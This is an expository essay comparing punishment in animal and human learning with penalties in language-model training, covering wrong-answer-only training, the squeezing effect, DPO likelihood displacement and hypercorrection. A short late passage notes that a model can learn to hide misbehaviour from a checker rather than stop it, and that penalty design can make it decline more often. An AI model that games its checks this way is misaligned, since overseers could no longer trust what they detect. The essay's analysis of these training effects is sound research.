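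The review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* warns that, in general, a drop in punished behaviour doesn't show what caused it. Animals do learn that a particular press causes a shock, but fear of the place also makes them press less.

Estes came to think that fear suppresses a response by weakening the motive for it. If so, punishment should suppress fear-driven behaviour less, and may even increase it. He cites experiments on "vicious circle" behaviour, in which animals kept making an escape response even though it now led to a shock. A pupil who makes mistakes out of anxiety might also make more of them under threat of punishment, though these experiments don't test that.

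### When punishment does work

In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that punishment can suppress behaviour very effectively. To do so, it has to be strong and follow the response immediately, every time. It works better if the learner can't escape it and has another way to earn the reward. It should start at full strength, because animals get used to shocks that increase gradually. Most of this evidence came from animals, as Solomon (1964) said of punishment research in general. According to Hearst, Skinner changed his mind about whether punishment could be effective, although he still advised against using it because of its emotional and social effects.

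Weak punishment can even make people quicker to do the punished action. In *Shocking action*, Eder et al. (2017) found that people began an action faster if it produced a mild shock, but not if the shock was strong. A harmless vibration also sped them up, so the mild shock was probably just a distinctive consequence that helped them call the action to mind.

Azrin and Holz also explained Estes's result differently. His rats received shocks only after the food had stopped, so the shocks may have signalled that no food was available. The end of the shocks would then have given the rats a reason to try the bar again. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, using three groups of rats that received shocks at different stages. They found some evidence for it in the group that, like Estes's rats, had first worked for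 food without shocks. All the other changes in behavior seemed to occur because something unpleasant had started or stopped.

Shahan and colleagues also argue that the temporary effects of punishment don't show that it is basically different from reward. That inference assumes that rewards strengthen behaviour directly, which the researchers think is wrong. Rewarded responses also fade when the reward stops, as they did in Estes's unpunished rats, and few people would conclude that rewards don't work.

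Punishment can also fail because the learner doesn't know which action led to it. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 167 people played a computer game in which they clicked on two planets to earn points. After a while, clicks on one planet also led to attacks that cost them points. Some players soon avoided that planet. Others disliked the attacks but didn't realise that their clicks caused them. Repeated attacks didn't change these players' behaviour, but many changed it once the researchers explained the connection. A third group carried on even after the explanation, and such players were more common when the punishment was rare.

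### Gains and losses in learning a movement

It is hard to say how strong a shock must be to match a given amount of food. Experiments on movement avoid much of this problem by using money. People make the same kind of reaches as in Izawa and Shadmehr's experiment, but the cursor's path rotates by 30 degrees all at once. A reward group typically earns 4 points for a hit, 3 for a miss of less than 10 degrees, and so on down to 0. A punishment group loses nothing for a hit and up to 4 points for a bad miss. Each punishment score is the matching reward score minus 4, so both groups get the same information about their reaches. Any difference in learning must therefore come from how people react to gains and losses.

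Joseph Galea and colleagues reported in 2015 that punishment made people adapt faster to a rotation of a cursor's movement, and that reward made them retain more of what they had learned. To measure retention, experimenters hide the cursor, stop giving scores and measure how much people keep correcting for the rotation.

Hill, Stringer and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment Feedback Impairs Memory and Changes Cortical Feedback-Related Potentials During Motor Learning*, found something similar with 42 adults in three groups. In the first 20 reaches after the rotation began, people who lost money missed by 18.3 degrees on average, compared with 23.3 for those who earned money and 24.5 for those without scores. Once the cursor was hidden, the punishment group did worst, missing by 16.7 degrees, compared with 10.4 for the reward group and 10.7 for the group without scores. On these figures, punishment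 harmed retention and reward did not improve it, though each group had only 14 people.

Other experiments agree with only part of this:

- Yin, Gao and Li (2023), in *The effect of combining punishment and reward can transfer to opposite motor learning*, divided 60 people into four groups. In the first half of training, those who lost points corrected for 13.6 degrees of the rotation on average, compared with 9.0 for those who gained points and 9.2 for those who saw meaningless numbers. Retention did not differ between the groups. People whose scores could be positive or negative averaged 14.8 degrees, but each degree of error also cost them twice as much money.
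- *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention* used a rotation of 40 degrees and found no benefit from punishment during learning.
- Otake, Senta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of individual differences in motor learning under reinforcement contexts*, tested 64 adults with the 30-degree rotation. The punishment group did not adapt faster. The two groups did differ in retention, but there was no group without scores, so the experiment can't show whether reward helped or punishment did harm.

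The studies may disagree because punishment pushes people to look for a deliberate strategy, such as aiming well to the right of the target. The researchers who used the 40-degree rotation suggest this explanation, since a rotation that large is so obvious that most people will look for a strategy even without punishment. This might also explain some of the retention results. Yin, Gao and Li told people to drop any strategy when the cursor disappeared, and the groups then performed alike. Hill and colleagues told people only to keep reaching for the target. Punishment may therefore affect what people decide to do more than the slower, automatic adjustment of the movement, although this doesn't account for every result.

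*The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment in which 48 beginners learned to bounce a ball on a paddle for up to 30 seconds. The beginners trained for three days, and each day ended with a test without points. The table shows the average number of bounces.

| | Reward | Punishment | No points |
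|---|---|---|---|
| Training, day 1 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Training, day 3 | 32.1 | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Final test, day 3 | 75.9 | 25.9 | 46.1 |

The scoring may explain part of the punishment group's early lead. Getting past ten bounces, about the beginners' level, saved that group 10 points but earned the reward group only 5. The scoring can't explain the final test result, in which people who had trained under punishment did much worse than those who had trained without points. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had 16 people. Still, judging the methods by their first-day results would have favored punishment, which came last in the final test.

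### Fear, avoidance and concealment

Any learner that can use feedback can learn from it, whether or not the feedback hurts. A learner can fear the consequence of a mistake only if it finds that consequence unpleasant. To avoid the task or hide a mistake, it must also be able to choose what to attempt and what to reveal.

Fear can change behaviour that isn't being punished. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats had to press the correct one of two levers and could first check which one it was. When the researchers began shocking them for wrong presses, the rats checked more, and some kept checking more after the shocks stopped. Errors can have emotional effects even without punishment, as they did for Terrace's pigeons.

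*A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists side effects of punishment that researchers have reported, including escape, avoidance, aggression and anxiety. It also notes recent evidence that these may be less widespread than psychologists used to believe. Punishment also affects the person who uses it. If a child stops shouting as soon as a parent slaps them, the parent gets a quick reward for slapping.

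Avoidance can look like success, because a pupil who never volunteers an answer makes no mistakes in class, and a chick that won't enter an alley doesn't enter the wrong one. Estes describes work by Robert Rescorla that suggests one way to limit this avoidance. If shocks come without warning, an animal comes to fear the whole setting, but if a signal always comes before a shock, it comes to fear only the signal.

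Concealment is harder to study in animals, but some evidence comes from people. In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked, but those from the punitive school were more likely to lie about it and better at keeping up the lie. The study did not assign children to the schools at random, so their families may have differed too.

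Amy Edmondson found a similar problem in hospitals in 1996. Nursing teams with better leadership had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to report them. Hiding mistakes hurts learning because nobody can correct a mistake they don't know about, and it also makes punishment look more effective than it is.

### Do people learn less from failure?

Simply being told they are wrong can hurt people who care about being right. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach argued in 2019 that this is enough to impair learning. In five studies with 1,674 people, participants answered questions with two options and were told whether they were right or wrong, so either verdict revealed the correct answer. Yet a later test showed that they learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. Paying them to learn did not remove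 the difference.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people learn less from their own failures because they stop paying attention when failure threatens their self-image. A simpler explanation is that learning from failure takes an extra step, since someone who hears "wrong" has to switch to the other option and remember that, rather than just remember their choice. Marsh's students also remembered a correction less well when they had to work it out themselves. But Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found that people learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which favours their explanation because learning from other people's failures takes the same extra step.

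Nina Keith and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 and also found that people learned less from failure than from success, but the gap was smaller when the feedback gave the right answer or when the task was framed in terms of losses. The finding therefore applies best when people are told only whether they were right or wrong. It doesn't contradict the guessing experiments, in which people made harmless mistakes and then saw the answer.

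If feeling bad about failure makes it harder to learn from errors, reducing that feeling should help. Abraham, McRae and Mangels (2019), in *"A" for Effort*, asked people 160 general knowledge questions and always showed them the right answer. One group sometimes received a lottery token for a plausible answer, even if it was wrong. After a reward, its members reported more concentration and more positive feelings than a control group did. Only the women corrected more of their errors on a test a day or two later, and only errors they had made with low confidence. This benefit didn't depend on whether the particular answer had earned a token, so the rewards seem to have changed their attitude to the whole task. The group included only 20 women, and the benefit was limited to one sex and one kind of error, so the finding needs to be replicated before teachers rely on it.

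### When avoiding a loss counts as a gain

The same outcome can be a reward in one setting and a punishment in another, which solves an old puzzle about how people learn to avoid losses. When someone makes the right choice and loses nothing, it isn't obvious what strengthens that choice, but losing nothing can itself be a reward when the alternative was a loss.

Stefano Palminteri and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people compare each outcome with the average for the setting. Their participants learned to choose between pairs of symbols. With some pairs they could win money or get nothing, and with others they could lose money or get nothing. Suppose that in a losing pair the better symbol costs 50 cents a quarter of the time and the worse one three quarters of the time. The average outcome for the pair is a loss of 25 cents, so losing nothing is 25 cents better than average:

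0 − (−25) = +25

In a winning pair with the same odds, the average is a gain of 25 cents, and getting nothing counts as −25.

The idea predicts that someone who has learned only relative values will prefer the better symbol in the losing pair, which loses money, to the worse symbol in the winning pair, which makes money. The first loses 12.5 cents per choice on average, which is 12.5 cents better than the average for its pair. The second gains 12.5 cents per choice on average, which is 12.5 cents worse than the average for its pair. Palminteri and colleagues found this preference when they later offered people symbols from different pairs, provided that people had also seen during training what the symbol they didn't choose would have paid. People had learned to avoid losses and to win money equally well.

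A teacher who takes marks off for every mistake may therefore be rewarding a pupil who expected to lose more. The pupil may feel relief, but comparing the result with the expectation requires no emotion. Training that measures a language model's answers against their group average makes a similar comparison, subtracting the average score from each answer's score.

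## What a penalty does inside a language model

Training subtracts the group average from each score, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the advantages. In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. If correct answers score 0 and wrong ones −1, the average is −0.75 and the advantages are the same. A trainer who gives only rewards therefore penalises wrong answers exactly as much as one who gives only negative scores.

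In the reaching experiments, each punishment score was a reward score minus 4. In some of the experiments, this shift changed how fast people adapted or how much they retained. The same shift would not affect the weight updates of a model trained on advantages, because it would cancel out when the advantages were computed.

Zhu and colleagues point out that when another model grades answers on a continuous scale, the same answer can get a positive or a negative reward depending on how it compares with the rest of the batch. Training would reinforce an answer graded 6 if the others got 4, and penalise it if they got 8, so "punishment" describes this only loosely.

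### Three updates to one question

Suppose again that a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 as the completion of "The capital of Australia is" and Canberra 0.30, and that Melbourne gets the remaining 0.10. Sydney is the common wrong answer, Canberra is the right answer, and Melbourne is the rare wrong answer.

Behind each probability is a raw score, called a logit. The model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. With a step size of 1, a penalty changes the logits like this:

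penalised answer: change = −(1 − its probability)

every other answer: change = + its probability

A penalty applies the fine-tuning update with its sign reversed. Each token's new probability is its old probability times e^(change in its logit), divided by the sum of these products over all tokens.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
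| Penalising Sydney: change in logit | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 | |
| Old probability × e^change | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.111 | 0.918 |
| New probability | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Penalising Melbourne: change in logit | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 | |
| Old probability × e^change | 1.093 | 0.405 | 0.041 | 1.539 |
| New probability | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Training on Canberra: change in logit | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 | |
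| Old probability × e^change | 0.329 | 0.604 | 0.090 | 1.024 |
| New probability | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Penalising Sydney helps a good deal, because Canberra, the correct answer, becomes as likely as Sydney. Penalising Melbourne makes the model worse, even though Melbourne is also wrong. Melbourne's probability falls almost to zero, but Canberra's falls too, from 0.30 to 0.26, so the chance of a wrong answer rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

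Canberra's logit rises by 0.30 under both penalties. But penalizing Melbourne also raises Sydney's logit by 0.60, which increases the total and leaves Canberra with a smaller share of the probability.

A step size of 1 is far larger than in real training, but smaller steps go in the same direction. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for small steps. When the trainer penalises one answer, another answer gains probability only if the two answers' probabilities add up to more than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which here is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Canberra therefore gains when the trainer penalises Sydney, because their probabilities add up to 0.90, but loses when the trainer penalises Melbourne, because theirs add up to only 0.40.

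### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested how far a model can improve through penalties alone. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, using eight answers per problem. One version of each model learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. For comparison, they trained other versions on both right and wrong answers, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method in which a second network estimates the baseline.

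The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 indicates whether the model can still reach the right answer within 256 attempts, so it falls if training makes the answers too alike. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a much harder set of 30 problems.

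| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with right answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone raised accuracy nearly as much as the standard methods did, and the model lost none of its range. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the differences in its last column come from only a few problems. Training on right answers alone also raised accuracy, but on MATH the model fell behind the untrained one with as few as four attempts each.

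The last row of the three-answer table shows how this can happen. Training on Canberra lowered the probability of every other answer. If the third answer had been a second correct solution instead of Melbourne, its probability would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.09, whereas a penalty on Sydney would have raised it to 0.12. Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained on right answers and stayed close to its original level when it trained on wrong ones.

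Yet on average, penalising wrong answers should have the same effect as training on right ones. In the example, the model answers Sydney 60 per cent of the time and Melbourne 10 per cent, so penalising those answers raises Canberra's logit by an average of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21. It answers Canberra 30 per cent of the time, and training on that answer raises the logit by an average of 0.3 × 0.70, which is also 0.21. The average changes to the Sydney and Melbourne logits match as well. The choice of zero is again arbitrary, since one trainer scores right answers 0 and wrong answers −1, the other scores them 1 and 0, and the two sets of scores differ only by a constant.

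The difference must therefore come from something the averages leave out, most likely chance in which answers the model writes. If the model solves a problem eight times out of eight, training on right answers still makes those eight solutions more likely and the correct solutions it didn't write less likely. The eight then come up more often and are reinforced again. Training on wrong answers does nothing here, because there are none. Subtracting a baseline would also stop this reinforcement, but Zhu and colleagues had to switch that step off. Within each of these two versions every answer had the same score, so the advantages would all have been zero.

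The results of YSS and colleagues fit this explanation and show that training on right answers doesn't have to narrow a model. They also used only right answers, but kept the group average as a baseline, so a problem the model always solved contributed nothing. Their method generally matched or beat three standard methods on mathematics and on questions that require several searches, and it did not reduce variety in the way Zhu and colleagues had found. On a further set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B trained with their method did worse than with GRPO in single attempts (36.4 against 45.1 per cent) but better with 32 attempts (76.7 against 70.0).

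Training only on wrong answers can eventually make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates, but not when right answers kept a tenth of their weight. YSS and colleagues found that a different small model, SmolLM3-3B, learned quickly from penalties but later collapsed.

The method also relies on what the model has already learned. A penalty on one answer shifts probability to the others according to how much each already has. If Canberra had started at 0.001 and Melbourne at 0.399, penalising Sydney would have lifted Melbourne to 0.60 and left Canberra at 0.001. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and they name this as a limitation. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first, and they trained it to answer without. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0 per cent on MATH,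 almost the 94.5 per cent it already achieved with the reasoning, so they made available an ability the model already had.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. In single attempts, the model averaged 48.6 per cent after training on wrong answers and 48.7 per cent after GRPO. With many attempts, the averages were 77.4 and 76.6 per cent. Training on wrong answers therefore again matched GRPO in single-attempt accuracy, but its advantage in variety, as reflected in the results with many attempts, was small.

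### The squeezing effect

The penalty on Melbourne illustrates what *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. Penalising an unlikely answer moves probability to the answer the model already favoured most, and other answers, including good ones, can become less likely.

According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), penalising an answer always makes it less likely and always makes the most probable of the other answers more likely. Among the remaining answers, likely ones tend to become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The effect is stronger when the model has put most of its probability on a few answers, as trained models often do, and also when the penalised answer was already improbable.

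Repeating the penalty makes the problem much worse. Three penalties in a row on Melbourne would lower Canberra's probability from 0.30 to 0.26, then 0.19, then 0.11, and Sydney would end at 0.89. A model learning from its own fresh answers would rarely receive these repeated penalties, because it generates Melbourne one time in ten at first and about one time in 38 after the first penalty. But a trainer using a fixed collection of wrong answers can penalise Melbourne in every pass through the data. This is another reason to use the model's own errors, and it has no obvious parallel in the research on people.

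Squeezing isn't always harmful. If Canberra had been the model's most probable answer, a penalty on any rare mistake would have raised its probability. Such penalties therefore do much less harm to a model that is usually right than to one that is usually wrong.

Penalties on common errors appear to be safe, as in the example so far, only when the whole answer is a single token. In a long wrong solution, every token receives the same penalty, and most of the likely ones are harmless, such as "the" or an equals sign. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tokens are fairly well protected, because the change in a token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so the logit of a token at 0.99 moves by only 0.01. YSS and colleagues tested this by training SmolLM3-3B on one class of token at a time, and both kinds of penalty eventually ruined the model. Penalising only the likely tokens in wrong answers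 made its text drift towards randomness. Penalising only the unlikely ones helped at first, but later the text became confident and repetitive.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that squeezing explains why reinforcement learning often raises accuracy without widening the range of problems a model can solve. In the paper's experiments, wrong answers scored 0 rather than −1 but still had negative advantages. Pass@128 did not rise steadily during training, but that alone doesn't establish squeezing as the cause, since reinforcing right answers also concentrates probability.

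### When the preferred answer loses too

In direct preference optimisation, the loss depends only on the gap between the better answer and the worse one. The gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the better answer's probability. According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, this fall happens when this kind of training runs for too long.

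It can't happen in the three-answer example. If the preferred answer is Canberra and the rejected one is Melbourne, training on Canberra lowers Sydney's logit by 0.60 and penalising Melbourne raises it by 0.60, so the two effects cancel and Canberra's probability rises to 0.56. In a real model they may not cancel, because the two updates act on different stretches of text in longer answers, and because the model computes all its logits from shared weights instead of storing a separate one for each answer.

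Razin and colleagues showed that shared weights are enough for a penalty on one answer to lower the probability of another. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while other answers, including "Yes", became more likely.

This is easier to see in a simplified model that places each word on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its internal state in the direction that leads from "Never" to "No", which is towards agreement. That shift favours "Yes" most. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues works in the same way. When two answers have similar internal representations, the difference between them may have little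 to do with what makes the preferred one good.

Displacement is harmless when the probability goes to a paraphrase. But when Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, displacement lowered its refusal rate on a set of such requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Leaving out the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

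The overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that other researchers also blame pairs of similar answers, though they measure similarity differently. It adds that direct preference optimisation tends to harm mathematical reasoning, where only a few answers are correct, so probability lost by one correct answer is unlikely to move to another.

This seems to clash with evidence cited by Di and colleagues that a model learns much more from near-miss wrong answers than from random ones. The two findings may be about different kinds of similarity. Razin and colleagues found that similarity inside the model identified the harmful pairs, whereas overlap in wording did not. A trainer can therefore use plausible wrong answers, but should check that the right answers aren't losing probability along with them.

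### Measurements and remedies from 2026

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how direct preference optimisation changed the probabilities of different texts in a model with 410 million weights. On average, it lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.4 and that of preferred answers by 11.9. A drop of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, which for an answer of 100 tokens is a fall of about 11 per cent per token. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6, slightly more than that of rejected ones, while the model's most likely text became more likely.

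The proposed remedy is to weaken the penalty once a rejected answer is improbable. In one version, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.20 receives 99 per cent of the normal penalty, and one at 0.05 receives about 8 per cent. With this change, preferred answers gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, although the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less. The improvement over the best alternative was small. That existing method achieved a gain of 1.0 by steering each answer's implicit reward, a measure of how far training has shifted its probability, towards a fixed target.

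Much of the displacement may come from a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this cause and reduces the displacement with an extra term in the loss.

A model can still lose accuracy when training keeps up the probability of the preferred answers. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on preferences about financial filings, and added ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers to hold their probability up. Their probability stayed roughly level, and more than 96 per cent of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from pushing the rejected ones down. Over eight runs, accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan suggests that this may be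 partly because the sorting task needs a bare label, while most of the preferred answers were long prose. Yuan did no comparison run without the added fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which part of the training caused the loss.

Wang and colleagues use a reinforcement learning method that shifts the probability lost by a penalised token towards the eight other tokens to which the original model gave the highest probability at that point. They chose eight because the next token of a correct solution was the model's most likely token 84 per cent of the time, but was among its top eight 97 per cent of the time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose from 48.7 per cent with GRPO to 50.7, and the average with many attempts rose from 76.6 to 78.1. On a small Llama model, GRPO had cut the score with many attempts from 55.1 to 43.8 per cent, and the new method brought it back only to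 47.1.

*ResRL* (2026) notes that wrong solutions share much of their content with right ones, so it reduces the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those in right answers. It reports accuracy in mathematics 9.4 per cent higher than with training on wrong answers alone.

Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with short periods of training the model to reproduce a sample of its own less likely answers, many of them wrong. On one set of competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached a pass@128 of 63.3 per cent, 10 percentage points more than with GRPO. If spreading probability over more answers can help even when some of them are wrong, the original training had probably narrowed the model's range of answers too much.

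These remedies come from separate experiments on small models, and nobody has compared them all under the same conditions. None of them relies only on lowering a wrong answer's probability.

### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, draws a much more favourable conclusion about negative signals. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on who is asking, what they know and many other interacting factors. A model trained on such comparisons instead learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreeing with the user. Errors are more clear-cut, in Cheng's view, because there is a definite answer to whether a statement is false or a reply contains instructions for a weapon. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers, and after enough of them nearly everything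 that remains is acceptable. Cheng presents no new experiments, but cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that negative signals can be enough.

The three-answer example contradicts the argument that prohibitions lead to better answers. Ruling out Melbourne leaves fewer possible answers, as Cheng says, but the model is then wrong more often. The argument would work for a filter that deleted Melbourne and divided its probability among the other answers in proportion to their own. Sydney would then rise to 0.67 and Canberra, the right answer, to 0.33. A penalty during training doesn't divide the probability that way.

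A penalty also doesn't rule an answer out permanently. If the trainer penalises Melbourne and then Sydney, Melbourne's probability recovers slightly, from 0.026 to 0.030. When answers share weights, penalising one can also make others that seem unrelated more likely again, as happened with "Yes" when the model learned to avoid "Never".

Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general law, while no number of confirming cases proves it. That point doesn't apply to a single fact, such as the capital of Australia. Learning that Canberra is right settles the question, whereas ruling out Melbourne leaves every other city possible. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, "right" and "wrong" were also two results of the same check, so one can't be discrete and reliable if the other is vague.

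The distinction that holds up is between things a trainer can check and things people can only judge. Cheng is probably right that facts and clear safety rules are better suited to checks than comparisons of taste are, and also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by prohibitions. But a check can reward as well as penalise, and the best overall results in Zhu and colleagues' table came from doing both.

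### Which effects of punishment have a counterpart

Much of punishment's effect on animals depends on its being unpleasant. Estes's rats stopped pressing the bar partly because they feared the box, and they started pressing again when it seemed safe. Animals also get used to shocks that increase gradually. A language model's update rule has no term for fear, relief or habituation, and the size of an update doesn't depend on whether the model can have experiences. When the penalties stop, the weights stay as they are until further training changes them. Fear and habituation are therefore not reasons to penalise models gently or to penalise them harshly from the start.

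Punishing an animal and penalizing a language model can have effects that look alike but have different causes. In rats, shocks for one action also suppressed other actions because the animals were afraid. In a model, a penalty on one answer can suppress others, including correct ones, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the answers share the same weights. A warning signal can confine an animal's fear to the moments of danger, but it would not protect a model's correct answers.

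Avoidance doesn't require fear either. If a model scores higher for declining to answer than for answering wrongly, training will make it decline more often on questions it usually gets wrong. Only the differences between scores matter, so scoring right answers, refusals and wrong answers as 1, 0 and −1 has the same effect as scoring them 101, 100 and 99. Whether or not trainers want this behaviour, they should expect it from any learner that follows its scores, including a chick that won't enter an alley.

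A model can learn to conceal misbehaviour in the same way, because its score reflects only what the checker detects. Training against detected misbehaviour can therefore make the model better at avoiding detection instead of better behaved.

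## Why people correct confident errors more often

The effect of a correction on people depends on how sure they were of their mistake, much as the effect of a penalty on a language model depends on how probable the penalised answer was. Someone who was certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember the correct answer, Canberra, than someone who was only guessing. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect, and its discoverers had expected the opposite.

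### The standard experiment

Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe first reported the effect in 2001. They asked people general knowledge questions, such as which poison Socrates took at his execution, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. After each rating, people learned whether they were right and saw the correct answer if they were wrong. The test went on until a person had given 15 right and 15 wrong answers. Five minutes later, people answered the questions again. This time they wrote three possible answers to each question and starred the one they believed.

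People were more likely to correct an error if they had been confident in it. *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence* (Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber, 2013) reports an average gamma correlation of 0.36 between confidence in an error and its later correction. Gamma compares pairs of errors by the same person, and counts only pairs in which the person was more confident in one error than the other and later corrected just one of them. A gamma of 0.36 means that in 68 per cent of these pairs, the person corrected the error they had been more confident in.

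Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected confident errors to be the hardest to correct. People tend to be most confident in answers that come to mind easily, so a confident error should be a strong memory. Under interference theory, a strong wrong answer should compete with the right answer more than a weak wrong answer does.

The confident errors were strong. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) gives figures for the 23 people who made errors at all three levels of confidence. The figures come from data that Butterfield and Metcalfe had presented at a conference in 2001.

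| Confidence in the error | Error corrected at the retest | Old error among the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

People usually still thought of a confident error at the retest, but they knew not to choose it.

People sometimes correct confident errors only a little more often than hesitant ones. Metcalfe told Scientific American that someone who says, without much confidence, that amethyst turns blue when heated is "not very likely to remember" that it turns yellow. But in the two experiments that Butterfield and Metcalfe published in 2006, people corrected 73 and 67 per cent of their low-confidence errors within the hour, compared with 82 and 77 per cent of their high-confidence errors.

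All these experiments showed people the right answer, and Butterfield and Metcalfe limit their claim to that case. The hypercorrection effect is therefore not evidence that people easily correct confident errors when told only that they are wrong.

### Surprise and attention

Butterfield and Metcalfe suggested that people pay more attention to a correction that surprises them. In 2006 they tested this by giving people a second task. While the right answer was on the screen for a second and a half, a faint tone sometimes sounded, and people had to press the space bar when they heard it. If a surprising answer took more of their attention, they should miss more tones.

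Participants missed more tones after confident errors than after less confident ones. In pairs of errors where a person heard one tone and missed the other, the missed tone came with the more confident error about 60 per cent of the time. After right answers, people missed more tones when they had been unsure. Apparently a mismatch between their confidence and the result drew their attention, rather than the mistake itself. They were also more likely to correct an error if they had missed the tone that came with its correction.

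In the first experiment, tones played more often after confident errors, and people might have adjusted to that. In the second, a tone accompanied 75 per cent of the answers on the screen, whatever the person's response, and the results were much the same.

The researchers measured attention but didn't control it. A question about someone's favourite subject might hold their attention and also have an answer they find easy to remember. Attention and correction would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

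Other measures suggest that people process these corrections differently. Raymond Kulhavy and colleagues found in 1976 that people spent longer on feedback after confident errors. Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2009 that people remembered incidental details of feedback better when it was surprising, such as the colour of the text or whether a man or a woman read it aloud.

In 2003 Butterfield and Jennifer Mangels recorded electrical activity from people's scalps. About 350 milliseconds after people learned whether they were right, a wave appeared towards the front of the head. It resembled the P3a, a response to novel or unexpected events. The wave was larger after confident errors than after hesitant ones, and larger for errors that people later corrected.

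Metcalfe and colleagues then ran a brain-imaging study in 2012. The anterior cingulate and a nearby frontal area, which often respond to conflict, were more active both when a confident answer was wrong and when a hesitant one was right. Two other areas responded only to confident errors. The researchers suggested that people were thinking of both answers at once and suppressing the wrong one. That would fit the retests, in which the old error often still came to mind. But each of these brain areas has several functions, so the scans can't show for certain what people were doing.

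### Half-knowing the right answer

Confident errors may also be easier to correct because people already partly know the answer. Sitzman and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a lot about European geography but names Glasgow as the capital of Scotland. The error is close to the truth, and this person has almost certainly heard of Edinburgh, so the correction only has to strengthen a connection between things they already know. Someone who guesses at the colour of heated amethyst probably has no such knowledge.

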